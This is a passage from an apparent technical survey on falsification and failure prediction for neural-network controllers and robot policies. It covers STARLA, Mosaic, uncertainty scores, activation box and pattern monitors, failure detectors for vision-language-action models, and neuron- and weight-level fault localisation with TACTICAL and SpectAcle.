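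STARLA first groups states for which the network outputs similar action values. It divides each action value by a bucket size d, rounds up, and puts two states in the same group if all the results match. With d = 1, a state with action values of 12.3 and 11.8 becomes (13, 12), and so does one with 12.9 and 11.1. A state with 12.3 and 12.1 becomes (13, 13) and goes into another group, although its values are closer to the first state's than the second state's are.

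The tool then learns which groups occur in failures. It describes each recorded episode (one run of the agent) by an unordered list of the groups the agent visited, and trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict whether the episode contains a fault. Zolfagharian and colleagues tried this on two small tasks. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole by moving left or right, and leaving the track counts as a fault. In the other task, the underpowered car in a valley, crossing the left edge counts as a fault.

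In Cart-Pole, prediction accuracy depends heavily on the bucket size d. With d = 0.005 there were 195,073 groups and the predictions were 63% accurate, slightly below the 65% that always predicting "no fault" would have achieved on the recorded episodes. With d = 1 there were 1,035 groups and the accuracy was 97%. With d = 100 only four groups remained, and the accuracy fell to 77%. For the valley car, any value of d from 0.5 to 1,000 gave 99% accuracy.

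A genetic search uses the predictions to build new episodes from old ones. It has three objectives: a low reward, a high predicted probability of a fault, and a small certainty gap, which is the average difference between the probabilities of the chosen action and the next most likely one. An episode has to do well on only one of them to be kept. The search changes episodes in two ways:

- Crossover joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another at a point where both are in the same group. This requires no simulation.
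- Mutation slightly changes one state, such as the angle of the pole, and simulates the rest of the episode from there.

A joined episode may be impossible, so STARLA replays the promising ones at the end. If the agent picks a different action from the planned one, STARLA shows it the planned state instead of the real one. If the agent then picks the planned action, the replay continues.

Zolfagharian and colleagues compare this substitution to sensor noise. They report that the two states had a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94% of such cases in Cart-Pole and 99% for the valley car. This is a loose test, because cosine distance compares only the directions of vectors, and 0.25 allows an angle of 41 degrees. The valley car's state consists of its position and its velocity, which is numerically much smaller, so positions of −0.3 and −0.9 count as nearly identical. Some of the reported faults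 may therefore depend on false observations, whereas a violation in ordinary falsification follows from the test input alone.

The table compares the average number of faulty episodes found by STARLA and by random testing. STARLA starts from a set of random episodes, and the rows differ in whether those episodes count towards the budget.

| Task | Episodes in the budget | STARLA | Random testing |
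|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, starting set not counted | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole, starting set counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Valley car, starting set not counted | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Valley car, starting set counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but faults were common to begin with. A third of the random Cart-Pole episodes contained one, partly because the reward did not penalise leaving the track. The random forest therefore had 733 faulty episodes to learn from, whereas it would have almost none for a controller that fails once in 10,000 drives. A tester who already has hundreds of violations also has less need of a search.

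To find what so many failures had in common, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees on the faulty episodes and obtained short rules, with a median precision of about 99% for Cart-Pole and 96% for the valley car. Under one Cart-Pole rule, an episode is faulty if the agent visits two particular groups and never visits a third. In the first two, the cart is near the right edge and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the agent can save the pole only by driving off the track. In the third, the cart still has room and the pole is nearly upright.

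### A coarse model of the closed loop

The cruise controller does not output a list of action values. For controllers like this one, *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) records the command, the system state and the robustness at each time step. It does not use hidden activations or any measure of the controller's confidence.

From 20,000 simulations with random test inputs, they build a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. They reduce the system's state to three numbers and divide the range of each into ten intervals, which gives up to 1,000 cells. They round the controller's command to a whole number. If the command in a cell was −2 on 50 occasions and the system moved to a particular neighbouring cell on ten of them, the model gives that move a probability of 0.2. A cell counts as unsafe if the lowest robustness recorded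 in it is below a threshold, and the program redraws the boundaries of cells that contain both safe and unsafe states. The safe and unsafe labels agreed with new simulations in 86% of cases for cruise control and in more than 99% for an engine's fuel supply and a chemical reactor.

The model can monitor the system while it runs. Every five seconds, Mosaic checks whether the system has more than an 80% chance of reaching an unsafe cell within ten steps, and if so, hands control to a conventional controller. For one cruise controller, this raised the share of safe time steps from 51% to 98% but lowered the share in which the car met its speed target from 91% to 64%. Safety got worse for the two fuel controllers because the conventional controller was less safe than the networks.

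Mosaic falsifies with a queue and nested loops much like FalsifAI's, but it queues a test input when the model predicts danger from the state the system reaches after five seconds. Hill climbing then starts from the queued input to lower the robustness.

Xie and colleagues included a version that fills the queue with random test inputs and ignores the model. The table gives the number of successes in 30 runs for controllers that learned by imitation.

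| Controller (hidden layers × neurons) and requirement | Random sampling | Breach | Mosaic without the model | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 3 × 50, keep a safe distance | 5 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Cruise, 3 × 50, recover within 5 s | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Cruise, 4 × 30, keep a safe distance | 2 | 4 | 19 | 20 |
| Cruise, 4 × 30, recover within 5 s | 0 | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| Fuel, 3 × 15, keep the air–fuel ratio | 6 | 7 | 19 | 12 |
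| Fuel, 4 × 10, keep the air–fuel ratio | 8 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Total of 180 runs | 21 | 38 | 85 | 94 |

Most of the improvement over Breach came from restarting hill climbing from random inputs, which raised the total from 38 to 85. The model added nine more. If two methods each succeeded half the time, a gap of nine or more would occur by chance in over a third of such comparisons. The model may help more elsewhere, since Mosaic did best on 13 of the 16 combinations of controller and requirement, and outright on nine. Still, the result strengthens the suspicion that restarts also account for much of FalsifAI's lead.

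Building one model also takes 20,000 simulations, enough for roughly 300 of Mosaic's successful searches, which averaged between 47 and 70 simulations in the six rows above. If the threshold for an unsafe cell is zero, the model can contain such a cell only when a random simulation has already broken the requirement there. The tester would then have a violation before building the model, so the model would be useful mainly for the monitor or for finding further failures.

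### Uncertainty as a search objective

A network may perform badly in situations that its training did not prepare it for, and uncertainty in its output might reveal those situations. Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or missing information in the situation. Testers are mainly interested in epistemic uncertainty.

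Monte Carlo dropout is a common way to estimate uncertainty for a network that outputs a single number. The tester runs the same input several times, each time switching off a random selection of neurons, and takes the variance of the outputs:

> uncertainty = (1/M) × [(c₁ − c̄)² + … + (c_M − c̄)²]

where c₁ to c_M are the outputs of M runs and c̄ is their average. If five runs of a cruise controller give −1.0, −1.1, −0.9, −1.0 and −1.0 m/s², the uncertainty is 0.004. If they give −3, 0, −1, 1 and −2, the average command is the same but the uncertainty is 2.

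Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, used this variance as one of four objectives in a search for images that a network mislabels. The network labels rocks, sand and soil in pictures of Mars, and they tested it alone rather than in a closed loop. They measured the overlap between its labels and the correct ones, so a lower score means the search found worse mistakes. The median score was 0.63 with the dropout variance and 0.64 with random images. The best objective, which checks whether the network labels a mirrored picture consistently, reached 0.44, compared with 0.50 for a search that used the correct labels.

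Attaoui and Pastore explain that inconsistent labels for a picture and its mirror image prove that one label is wrong, while a high dropout score does not guarantee an error. A simpler explanation may be that the search favoured the pictures about which the network was most certain, because it minimises its objectives and the printed formula for dropout is the variance itself. The program may reverse the sign, but the paper does not mention this, so the result is weak evidence against using uncertainty as a guide.

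Variance can also mislead when several actions are equally good. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a network that sometimes proposes one and sometimes the other has high variance even when it is not likely to fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) makes this point and instead uses an entropy score to warn of failures while the robot is working. According to *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), however, this score and others that rely on the spread of a single network's outputs mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty. That paper also compares scores that measure how much two separately trained networks disagree.

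For agents with action values, researchers disagree on whether to search for states where the agent's preference among actions is weak or strong. STARLA looks for small certainty gaps because a slight change can then make the agent choose another action. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) calls a state critical when the agent strongly prefers a few actions to all others, since this suggests that the choice has serious consequences. A small gap may only mean that the choice is unimportant, as it is on an empty road.

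*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) tested the opposite of STARLA's objective in a closed loop. It trained a second agent to create dangerous traffic situations for a self-driving car and rewarded that agent when the car's action values were spread widely. This reward worked better than one based on rules of thumb, but it identified dangerous driving poorly. Replacing the action values with a classifier that recognises critical situations led to failures in which the car drove more dangerously.

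### Controllers that are confident and wrong

Guidance by uncertainty fails when a controller makes a mistake with high confidence. Suppose a simplified cruise controller chooses between braking and holding its speed, and computes a score of −x for braking and x for holding, where x is a measurement that stayed between −1 and 1 during training. The probability of holding is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 1 this is 88%, and the certainty gap is 0.76. At x = 5, far outside the training range, the probability is 99.995% and the gap is almost 1. If the right action at x = 5 is to brake, the controller is wrong there with higher confidence than it has anywhere in the training range.

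A search for small gaps would move towards x = 0, where both actions have a probability of 50%. If the lead car is far away at that point, either action is safe, so the search simulates harmless drives far from the failure.

A second network may not help, since two networks that learned from the same drives can extend the same pattern to x = 5 and agree on the wrong action. Dropout has a similar weakness, because the network can still make the same mistake with a few neurons switched off. STARLA is less vulnerable to this problem because it can also select an episode for a low reward or a high predicted probability of a fault. But its comparison with random testing covers all three objectives together, so it does not show what the certainty gap contributed.

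Failures without clear signs of uncertainty are common in at least one real system. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 5,000 drone flights past obstacles. They used PX4-Avoidance, an obstacle-avoidance program that they do not treat as a neural network, and took inconsistent movement commands within a short time as a sign of uncertainty. In two sets of flights, 11% to 36% of unsafe states occurred without significant signs of uncertainty. Only 50% to 74% of the uncertain decisions led to an unsafe state.

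A search guided only by hesitation could therefore miss up to about a third of the unsafe states in these flights, and a quarter to a half of the hesitations it found would not lead to danger. Khatiri and colleagues suggest combining such output signals with information from inside the controller.

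## Unfamiliar activations as a sign of where failures lie

When a controller makes a mistake with high confidence, its output gives no warning. Its hidden neurons may still give one, because in a situation unlike any in training they may take new values or new combinations of values. An activation monitor is a program that stores a compact summary of the network's activations on known data and later flags any activations that fall outside it.

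FalsifAI's activation coverage also looks for new behaviour, but it compares each test with earlier tests. A monitor usually compares each test with the network's training data, so the test's score does not depend on earlier tests. Most monitors were developed for networks that interpret camera images, and these monitors run during operation so that a vehicle can slow down or hand over control. A tester could use the same scores to decide where to look for failures.

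### Building a box monitor

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling enclose the known activations in boxes. The example in Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), *Outside the Box*, is a network that sorts inputs into two classes, here called A and B. Nine training inputs produce the following values in two hidden neurons:

| Class | Values of neuron 1 and neuron 2 |
|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) |
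| B | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) |

The box for a class runs from the lowest to the highest value of each neuron. For class A, the range is 0.30 to 0.52 for neuron 1 and 0.45 to 0.51 for neuron 2. For class B, it is 0 to 0.04 for neuron 1 and 0.27 to 0.39 for neuron 2.

For a new input, the monitor checks whether the neurons' outputs lie inside the box of the class that the network predicts. If the network predicts A and the neurons output (0.45, 0.50), the monitor accepts the prediction. It rejects (0.20, 0.42) whatever the network predicts, because this point lies outside both boxes. The point (0.02, 0.30) lies only inside B's box, so the monitor accepts it if the network predicts B and rejects it if the network predicts A.

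A point outside the box differs from the recorded ones, but a point inside may differ too, since the box also covers the empty space between them. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this space by dividing each class into clusters of similar points and drawing a box around each cluster.

A controller has no classes, so a tester would have to draw one box around all the recorded activations or a separate box for each command, such as braking or accelerating. For the cruise controller with 40 hidden neurons, each box takes 80 numbers to store and at most 80 comparisons per time step to check. In the small example, a single box around all nine points would span 0 to 0.52 for the first value and 0.27 to 0.51 for the second. It would accept (0.10, 0.48), although no training input produced such a low first value with such a high second one.

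### On–off patterns and small disturbances

A pattern monitor catches new combinations of this kind. It gives each neuron a threshold, writes 1 if the neuron's output exceeds it and 0 otherwise, and stores every pattern that occurs on the training data. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4, all inputs of class A produce the pattern 11 and all inputs of class B produce 00. The point (0.10, 0.48) produces 01, which is new, so the monitor raises a warning. However, it accepts (5, 5), which also produces 11, while a box monitor would reject it. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) also describes a version that divides each neuron's values into four ranges, which can catch both new combinations and points like (5, 5).

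Both monitors raise false alarms when a harmless change, such as slightly different daylight, pushes an activation just past a limit. Cheng therefore widens the summary while building it. For each training input, a program assumes that each input value could change by up to Δ and calculates the resulting lower and upper bounds layer by layer, up to the monitored neurons. The box must contain these neurons' bounds as well as their recorded values.

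Suppose the bounds for the first input of class A lie 0.06 on either side of 0.30 and 0.45. The box for A then extends down to 0.24 and 0.39. In the pattern monitor, neuron 2 could now fall on either side of its threshold of 0.4, so the program stores both 11 and 10. This guarantees that no input within Δ of a training input triggers a warning, although the network's output for such an input may still be wrong.

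Cheng tried the method on a laboratory race track, with a network that turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle. Under normal conditions, the best standard monitor had a false-positive rate of 0.62%, and the robust version cut this to 0.125%. At ten images a second, the standard monitor would raise a false alarm every 16 seconds on average, and the robust one every 80 seconds. Both detected new conditions, such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, at roughly the same rate. Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary, and found that some monitors with no false alarms raised hardly any warnings.

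### Box monitors since 2025

Checking whether activations lie inside a box gives only a yes-or-no result, which is of little use for ranking tests. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the monitored values that lie outside their range. The score is the lowest count among the clusters' boxes, so if three values lie outside one box and seven outside another, the score is three. The method also covers several layers at once. In tests on image classifiers, it separated familiar from unfamiliar images well.

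Detecting errors is a harder test for a box monitor. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used one on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. They compared the box monitor with two checks that don't use the network. One rejects images taken from outside the specified approach path, and the other rejects images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or edges.

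| Check | Images rejected with an error | Images rejected without an error | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Box monitor | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The first two columns give shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them. Rejecting images at random would give about 20% in the last column, so the two checks on the input were barely better than chance at finding errors. The box monitor was nearly twice as good as chance, although it caught only a fifth of the errors. Dario and colleagues consider such monitors too disruptive for safety-critical use because they reject too many correct results. In testing, a false alarm wastes only one test, so a score that nearly doubles the share of tests that find errors could already be useful.

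This advantage did not hold for all corrupted images. Under the strongest random noise, the network made an error on 81.6% of all images, but on only 36% of those the box monitor rejected. A tester who followed the monitor would have found fewer errors than one who chose images at random, possibly because the monitor examines only objects the network has detected and so may have nothing to check when the network misses the runway. The check on image statistics caught every error under this noise, but only because it rejected every image.

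### Unfamiliar, wrong and unsafe

An activation monitor measures how unfamiliar a network's activations are, while falsification searches for unsafe behaviour of the closed loop. Whether unfamiliar activations help locate unsafe behaviour depends partly on whether the network's output is wrong when they occur.

| | Meaning | Example in cruise control | Needed to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | The activations differ from those on known data | The lead car is closer than in any training drive | Recorded activations |
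| Wrong | The output differs from the correct one | The controller accelerates when it should brake | A correct output for comparison |
| Unsafe in closed loop | The system breaks its requirement | The distance falls below the safe minimum | A simulation or a real drive |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how closely unfamiliar images match the ones a classifier gets wrong. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using the known origin of each image, and checked how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. Across 18 experiments with images of unknown classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, and it was lower still for altered images. The remaining errors occurred on familiar images. One of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

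Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images moderately, a network still classified 80% of them correctly, compared with 94% before. They also found that the monitors best at detecting unfamiliar images were not always the best at detecting errors.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that tests whether the activations contain the features the network's output normally relies on. This is a more specific check than whether the activations are unfamiliar. An image can look valid and produce a confident output even when these features are missing.

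A wrong output does not always make the closed loop unsafe. *KG-ASG* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic situations, therefore measures success in closed loop, where a car can brake, avoid the other vehicle or replan. The loop can also become unsafe without a wrong command, for example when the lead car brakes so hard at a short distance that no command from the follower can keep the required gap.

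### Ranking conditions before any test

Testing a real robot under many conditions is slow and expensive, so it would help to know in advance which conditions are likely to cause failures. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict this from a robot policy's internal response to edited images. A policy is the robot's controller, here a neural network that turns camera images into arm movements. Their method, RoboART, works as follows for each condition:

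1. Take images from the start of episodes held out from training, and use an image generator to edit the new condition into them, for example by adding a person beside the table. A model that can compare images picks the best of four edits or discards them all.
2. Run the policy on each edited image and record its embedding, a set of internal values that summarises what the policy has extracted from the image. For one of the policies, this is 512 numbers.
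3. Measure how far each embedding lies from the most similar embeddings of ordinary training images.
4. Count the share of edited images whose distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is 1 minus this share.

Majumdar and colleagues choose the threshold so that the prediction is correct for ordinary conditions. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, about 35% of ordinary images exceed the threshold. If 85 of 100 images with a higher table exceed the same threshold, the predicted success rate is 15%.

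This matches the number of unusual images to the number of failures, but the policy may fail on different images. The method is therefore better for ranking whole conditions than for choosing individual tests.

#### Checks on a real robot

Majumdar and colleagues tested two grasping policies trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. They compared the predictions with more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, at least 20 per policy in each of twelve conditions. The conditions were three colours of lighting, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a change in table height.

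| | Policy with a motion planner | Policy without a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between predicted and measured success | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average prediction error | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the method put all twelve conditions in the right order. For the policy with a planner, the method correctly predicted that changing the table height would reduce success much more than having a person stand nearby. The measured success rate fell from about 65% to about 10% with the new table height and barely changed with the person present.

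Majumdar and colleagues describe both prediction errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. This is convincing for the error of 0.10. If the true success rate is 50%, the rate measured in 20 trials differs from it by 0.09 on average, so even a perfect prediction would appear to be off by about this much. The other error, 0.19, is twice as large, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The method also correctly predicted that the policy without a planner would degrade more under blue lighting and the change in table height. A score that compared only the images would have been the same for both policies. This suggests that the embeddings contain information about the policy's own weaknesses.

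Majumdar and colleagues also calculated the scores from real images of the twelve conditions to find out how much error came from the image editing. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited images, although there were only about 20 real images per condition instead of 100. So better editing would probably not remove most of the error. Majumdar and colleagues list the imperfect link between unusual embeddings and failures as a separate limitation.

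Because the method uses only the first image of an episode, it can miss problems that develop later. It also cannot detect changes that aren't visible in the image, such as an object that looks the same but is heavier.

#### Using the ranking to collect training data

Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy with a planner was predicted to perform worst, and trained it further on them. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in these conditions, and two- to fivefold under other lighting and table colours for which it had no new data. They did not compare this with training on demonstrations from three randomly chosen conditions, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from using the ranking to choose conditions.

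### Predicting failures from inside a robot policy

Vision-language-action models are large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. *SAFE* (2025) argues that unfamiliarity is a poor sign of failure in these models because they often face tasks that were not part of their training. It presents a detector, a small network trained on both successful and failed runs, that reads the model's last hidden layer during a run and outputs a failure score.

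The simulated experiments measure how often a failed run scores higher than a successful one, which would be 50% by chance. The detector's simpler version averaged 81.4% on tasks included in its training and 78.0% on new tasks. The best method based on distances between embeddings averaged 81.3% and 73.9%, respectively. These distances already use failures, because they measure whether an embedding lies closer to failed runs than to successful ones. Scores based on the uncertainty of the model's outputs were mostly lower.

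The difference was larger in a harder comparison by Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the start of the failure, and averaged the share of failures detected over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A detector whose alarms were equally common in successful runs and before failures would score 20. When the new tasks required a skill that was absent from the detector's training data, the results were:

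| Detector | Familiar tasks | Tasks with a new skill |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings (Mahalanobis) | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| SAFE, version with memory | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| VLA-TuG, by Podolinsky and colleagues | 67.8 | 39.0 |

The distance score was the best on familiar tasks and the worst on new skills, probably because all activations look unusual during a new skill, whether the robot succeeds or not. This is a problem for using unfamiliarity to guide a search for failures, since such a search often leads into new situations. VLA-TuG learns only from the part of a failed run before the failure, which may help it recognise an approaching failure rather than its aftermath. A language model labelled the time of each failure, so some labels may be wrong.

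#### Warnings before the point of no return

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, checked whether warnings came while the robot could still recover. They saved the simulator's state at intervals during each run, restarted the policy several times from each saved state, and counted the successes to estimate the chance of success. They defined the point of no return as the first moment from which this estimate stayed at 10% or less. Comparing the warnings with this point connects the activations directly to the behaviour of the closed loop.

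Their detector used activations averaged over 40 time steps. The table shows its performance at three alarm thresholds.

| Alarm threshold | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Successful runs flagged | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 64% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 55% | 25% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 33% | 14% | 70 steps |

The activations therefore contain some early information about failures, but the threshold that catches 88% of the failures in time also flags 64% of the successful runs. Rogers and colleagues broke the activations down into 2,048 features and looked for those linked to failure. Of the 30 runs in which one feature was strongest, 29 failed. In the failed runs they inspected, the robot had stopped moving near the object it was meant to pick up. The feature may just be a result of the robot being stuck, not the cause.

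#### Good rankings with too many alarms

A detector can score well in a ranking test and still raise many false alarms. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced a model's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, a simple detector ranked a step shortly before the failure above another step 97% of the time. But it also raised an average of 3.3 alarms per run when the images were normal. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because the model failed in 43 of 100 normal runs.

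The 97% is probably too optimistic for new situations, since Mahato and Ren built and tested the detector on the same tasks and starting positions. When they shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the figure fell to 69%. They also report no failures in 100 runs with altered colours. That result is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures under normal conditions, so it is weak evidence that altered colours are harmless.

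### From detecting failures to choosing tests

None of these works uses a monitor's score to choose the next test. The table shows what each uses the score for. *RAPT* by Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) monitors humanoid robots by comparing their actual behaviour with a prediction, without using the controller's activations. It detected 89% of abnormal runs in 78 hardware trials. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) predicts a failure from a robot policy's activations so that the robot can recover.

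| Work | Main use of the score |
|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues, Cheng, Yahiaoui and colleagues, Dario and colleagues | Detecting unfamiliar inputs or errors |
| *SAFE*, Mahato and Ren, Rogers and colleagues, Munn and colleagues | Detecting failures or abnormal behaviour during a run |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* | Deciding when to intervene during a run |
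| Majumdar and colleagues | Ranking conditions before testing and choosing where to collect training data |

Majumdar and colleagues come closest, but they tested all twelve conditions regardless of the predictions. They propose, as future work, a search in several rounds that would start with a few conditions, predict the success rate for each, and then add conditions similar to those with the lowest predicted rates.

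A tester running a controller in simulation could change FalsifAI's outer loop to queue test inputs with a high monitor score instead of those that raise coverage. However, the controller's activations during a drive depend on how the plant responds, so the tester would have to simulate each drive before scoring it.

The figures from Rogers and colleagues give a rough idea of the possible benefit. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test inputs lead to a failure. At the strictest threshold, the detector would flag about 7 of these and 137 of the 980 harmless ones. Failures would make up 4.6% of the flagged tests, compared with 2% of all tests. Starting local searches from the flagged tests might therefore be more productive, but using only these would ignore two-thirds of the known failures.

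For the cruise controller, a simpler score that compares its three inputs directly with those from the training drives might work just as well, because the inputs fully determine the activations. Activations are more useful when the input is a camera image. In the runway experiment, the box monitor identified errors better than simple image statistics did.

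## Tracing violations to neurons and weights

After a search finds violations, an engineer needs to know which part of the controller to change. The recorded activations can help because they show which neurons were active in failing drives and which in passing ones. Programmers use the same comparison to find bugs in ordinary software. They record which lines of code each test runs and give higher suspicion scores to lines that run in many failing tests and few passing ones.

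*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied this idea to image classifiers by scoring neurons instead of lines of code. The method needs a correct label for every image. A controller's commands have no such labels, so Lyu and colleagues built TACTICAL, which evaluates each simulation against an STL requirement.

### Counting activity before the violation

TACTICAL works in five steps:

1. Run a set of tests in closed loop and record every neuron's output.
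2. Check each simulation against the requirement. If it breaks the requirement, find the moment when the violation begins.
3. For each neuron, check whether it met a chosen activation criterion. In a failing test, use only the recording from before the violation. In a passing test, use all of it.
4. Count the failing tests in which the neuron was active and inactive, and do the same for the passing tests.
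5. Turn the four counts into a suspicion score and list the neurons with the highest scores.

Step 3 ignores activity after a violation because it cannot have caused the violation. If the follower gets too close at 12 seconds, a neuron that triggers hard braking at 13 seconds is reacting to the violation. But the cut-off also gives neurons less time to become active in failing tests, 12 seconds in this example compared with 50 in a passing test. So a neuron that usually becomes active late in a drive will look less suspicious than one that becomes active early, even if both contribute equally to failures.

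The formula that worked best in step 5 is called Tarantula:

> suspicion = F ÷ (F + P)

F is the share of failing tests in which the neuron was active, and P is the same share for passing tests. For a neuron that was active in 30 of 40 failing tests and 20 of 60 passing tests, F is 0.75, P is 0.33, and the score is 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.33) = 0.69. A neuron active in the same share of both groups scores 0.5.

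Tarantula can overrate rare activity, because it gives the highest possible score, 1, to a neuron that was active in a single failing test and no passing test. The Jaccard formula, which came second, avoids this by dividing the number of failing tests in which the neuron was active by the total number of failing tests plus the number of passing tests in which it was active. With 40 failing tests, the rarely active neuron scores 1 ÷ 40 = 0.025, while a neuron that was active in 30 failing tests and 20 passing tests scores 30 ÷ (40 + 20) = 0.5.

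### How many altered neurons TACTICAL finds

To measure how well the scores work, Lyu and colleagues deliberately damaged controllers. They began with twelve combinations of a controller and a requirement, covering cruise control, an engine's fuel supply, a water tank and a steam condenser. Each controller passed all 100 of its tests. They then replaced one, two or three weights with random values from the range of the network's existing weights, and kept the damaged controller if it passed between 10% and 90% of the tests. This produced 3,504 faulty controllers, of which they used 716 to choose the settings of the criteria and the other 2,788 for the main experiment.

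The table shows the share of altered neurons that appeared in TACTICAL's lists, averaged over seven suspicion formulas and over lists containing up to 20% of the neurons. Random lists of the same lengths would contain about 10% of the altered neurons.

| Controller (hidden layers × neurons) and requirement | Positive change | Instant | Persistent top-k | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 4 × 10, recover within 5 s | 11.1% | 8.5% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
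| Cruise, 3 × 15, keep a safe distance | 24.3% | 20.8% | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| Fuel, 3 × 15, keep the air–fuel ratio | 29.5% | 26.8% | 14.6% | 9.9% |
| Water tank, 3 × 5, keep the level | 17.3% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 10.0% |
| Condenser, 4 × 10, keep the pressure | 28.0% | 27.9% | 33.5% | 10.1% |
| Condenser, 4 × 15, keep the pressure | 10.0% | 10.0% | 16.9% | 10.1% |
| Average of all twelve combinations | 21.1% | 20.0% | 16.9% | 10.0% |

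Positive change, a large rise in a neuron's output, was the best criterion overall. It found about twice as many altered neurons as chance would, but still missed about four out of five on average.

On the larger condenser network, it was no better than chance. The instant, positive-change and negative-change criteria gave identical results there, which suggests that nearly every neuron met them in nearly every test and so got the same score. Persistent top-k did better, perhaps because only a few neurons in a layer can be in the top k at any moment. On the smaller cruise controller with the recovery requirement, three of the eight criteria did worse than a random list.

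Persistent top-k did best on more of FalsifAI's benchmarks than any other criterion, but was among the worst at finding altered neurons. A criterion that helps a search find violations may therefore be a poor choice for explaining them.

Lyu and colleagues compared sets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 tests. Each larger set produced significantly more accurate lists than the smaller ones, although the differences were small.

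### Ranking weights by their influence

TACTICAL counts a neuron as active even if its output barely affects the command, and it counts each test only once, however long the neuron was active. *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by scoring individual weights at every time step.

They first calculate each weight's forward impact by multiplying the weight's share of its neuron's total input by the derivative of the controller's command with respect to that neuron's output, then taking the absolute value. For example, if three connections contribute 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 to a neuron, their absolute values add up to 1, so the first weight's share is 0.6. If the command changes by 0.5 for each unit of the neuron's output, that weight's forward impact is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

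At each time step, SpectAcle treats the k weights with the highest impact in each layer as active. It counts how many time steps each weight was active and how many it was inactive, separately for passing and failing tests. Like TACTICAL, it ignores everything after the start of a violation, but it scales up the counts from failing tests to make up for the missing time. If a 50-second drive fails after 20 seconds, each time step before the failure counts 2.5 times.

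Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two weights, two tests and k = 1. Each test has four time steps, and the second test fails at the third step.

| | Impact in the passing test | Impact in the failing test |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 1.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Weight 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.9, 2.3 |

In the passing test, weight 1 has the higher impact at three steps and weight 2 at one. In the failing test, weight 2 has the higher impact at all three steps, and scaling by 4/3 raises this count to 4. Under the Jaccard formula, weight 2 scores 4 ÷ (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8 and weight 1 scores 0.

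A weighted version gives more importance to steps shortly before the violation. A step at time t has weight 0.54 − 0.46 × cos(πt/τ), where τ is the time when the violation begins, so the weight rises from 0.08 at the start to 1 at the violation. The weighted version did better in 63% of comparisons and the unweighted one in 32%, so a controller's decisions shortly before a violation seem to be more informative about the fault than earlier ones.

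#### Results on 6,067 faulty controllers

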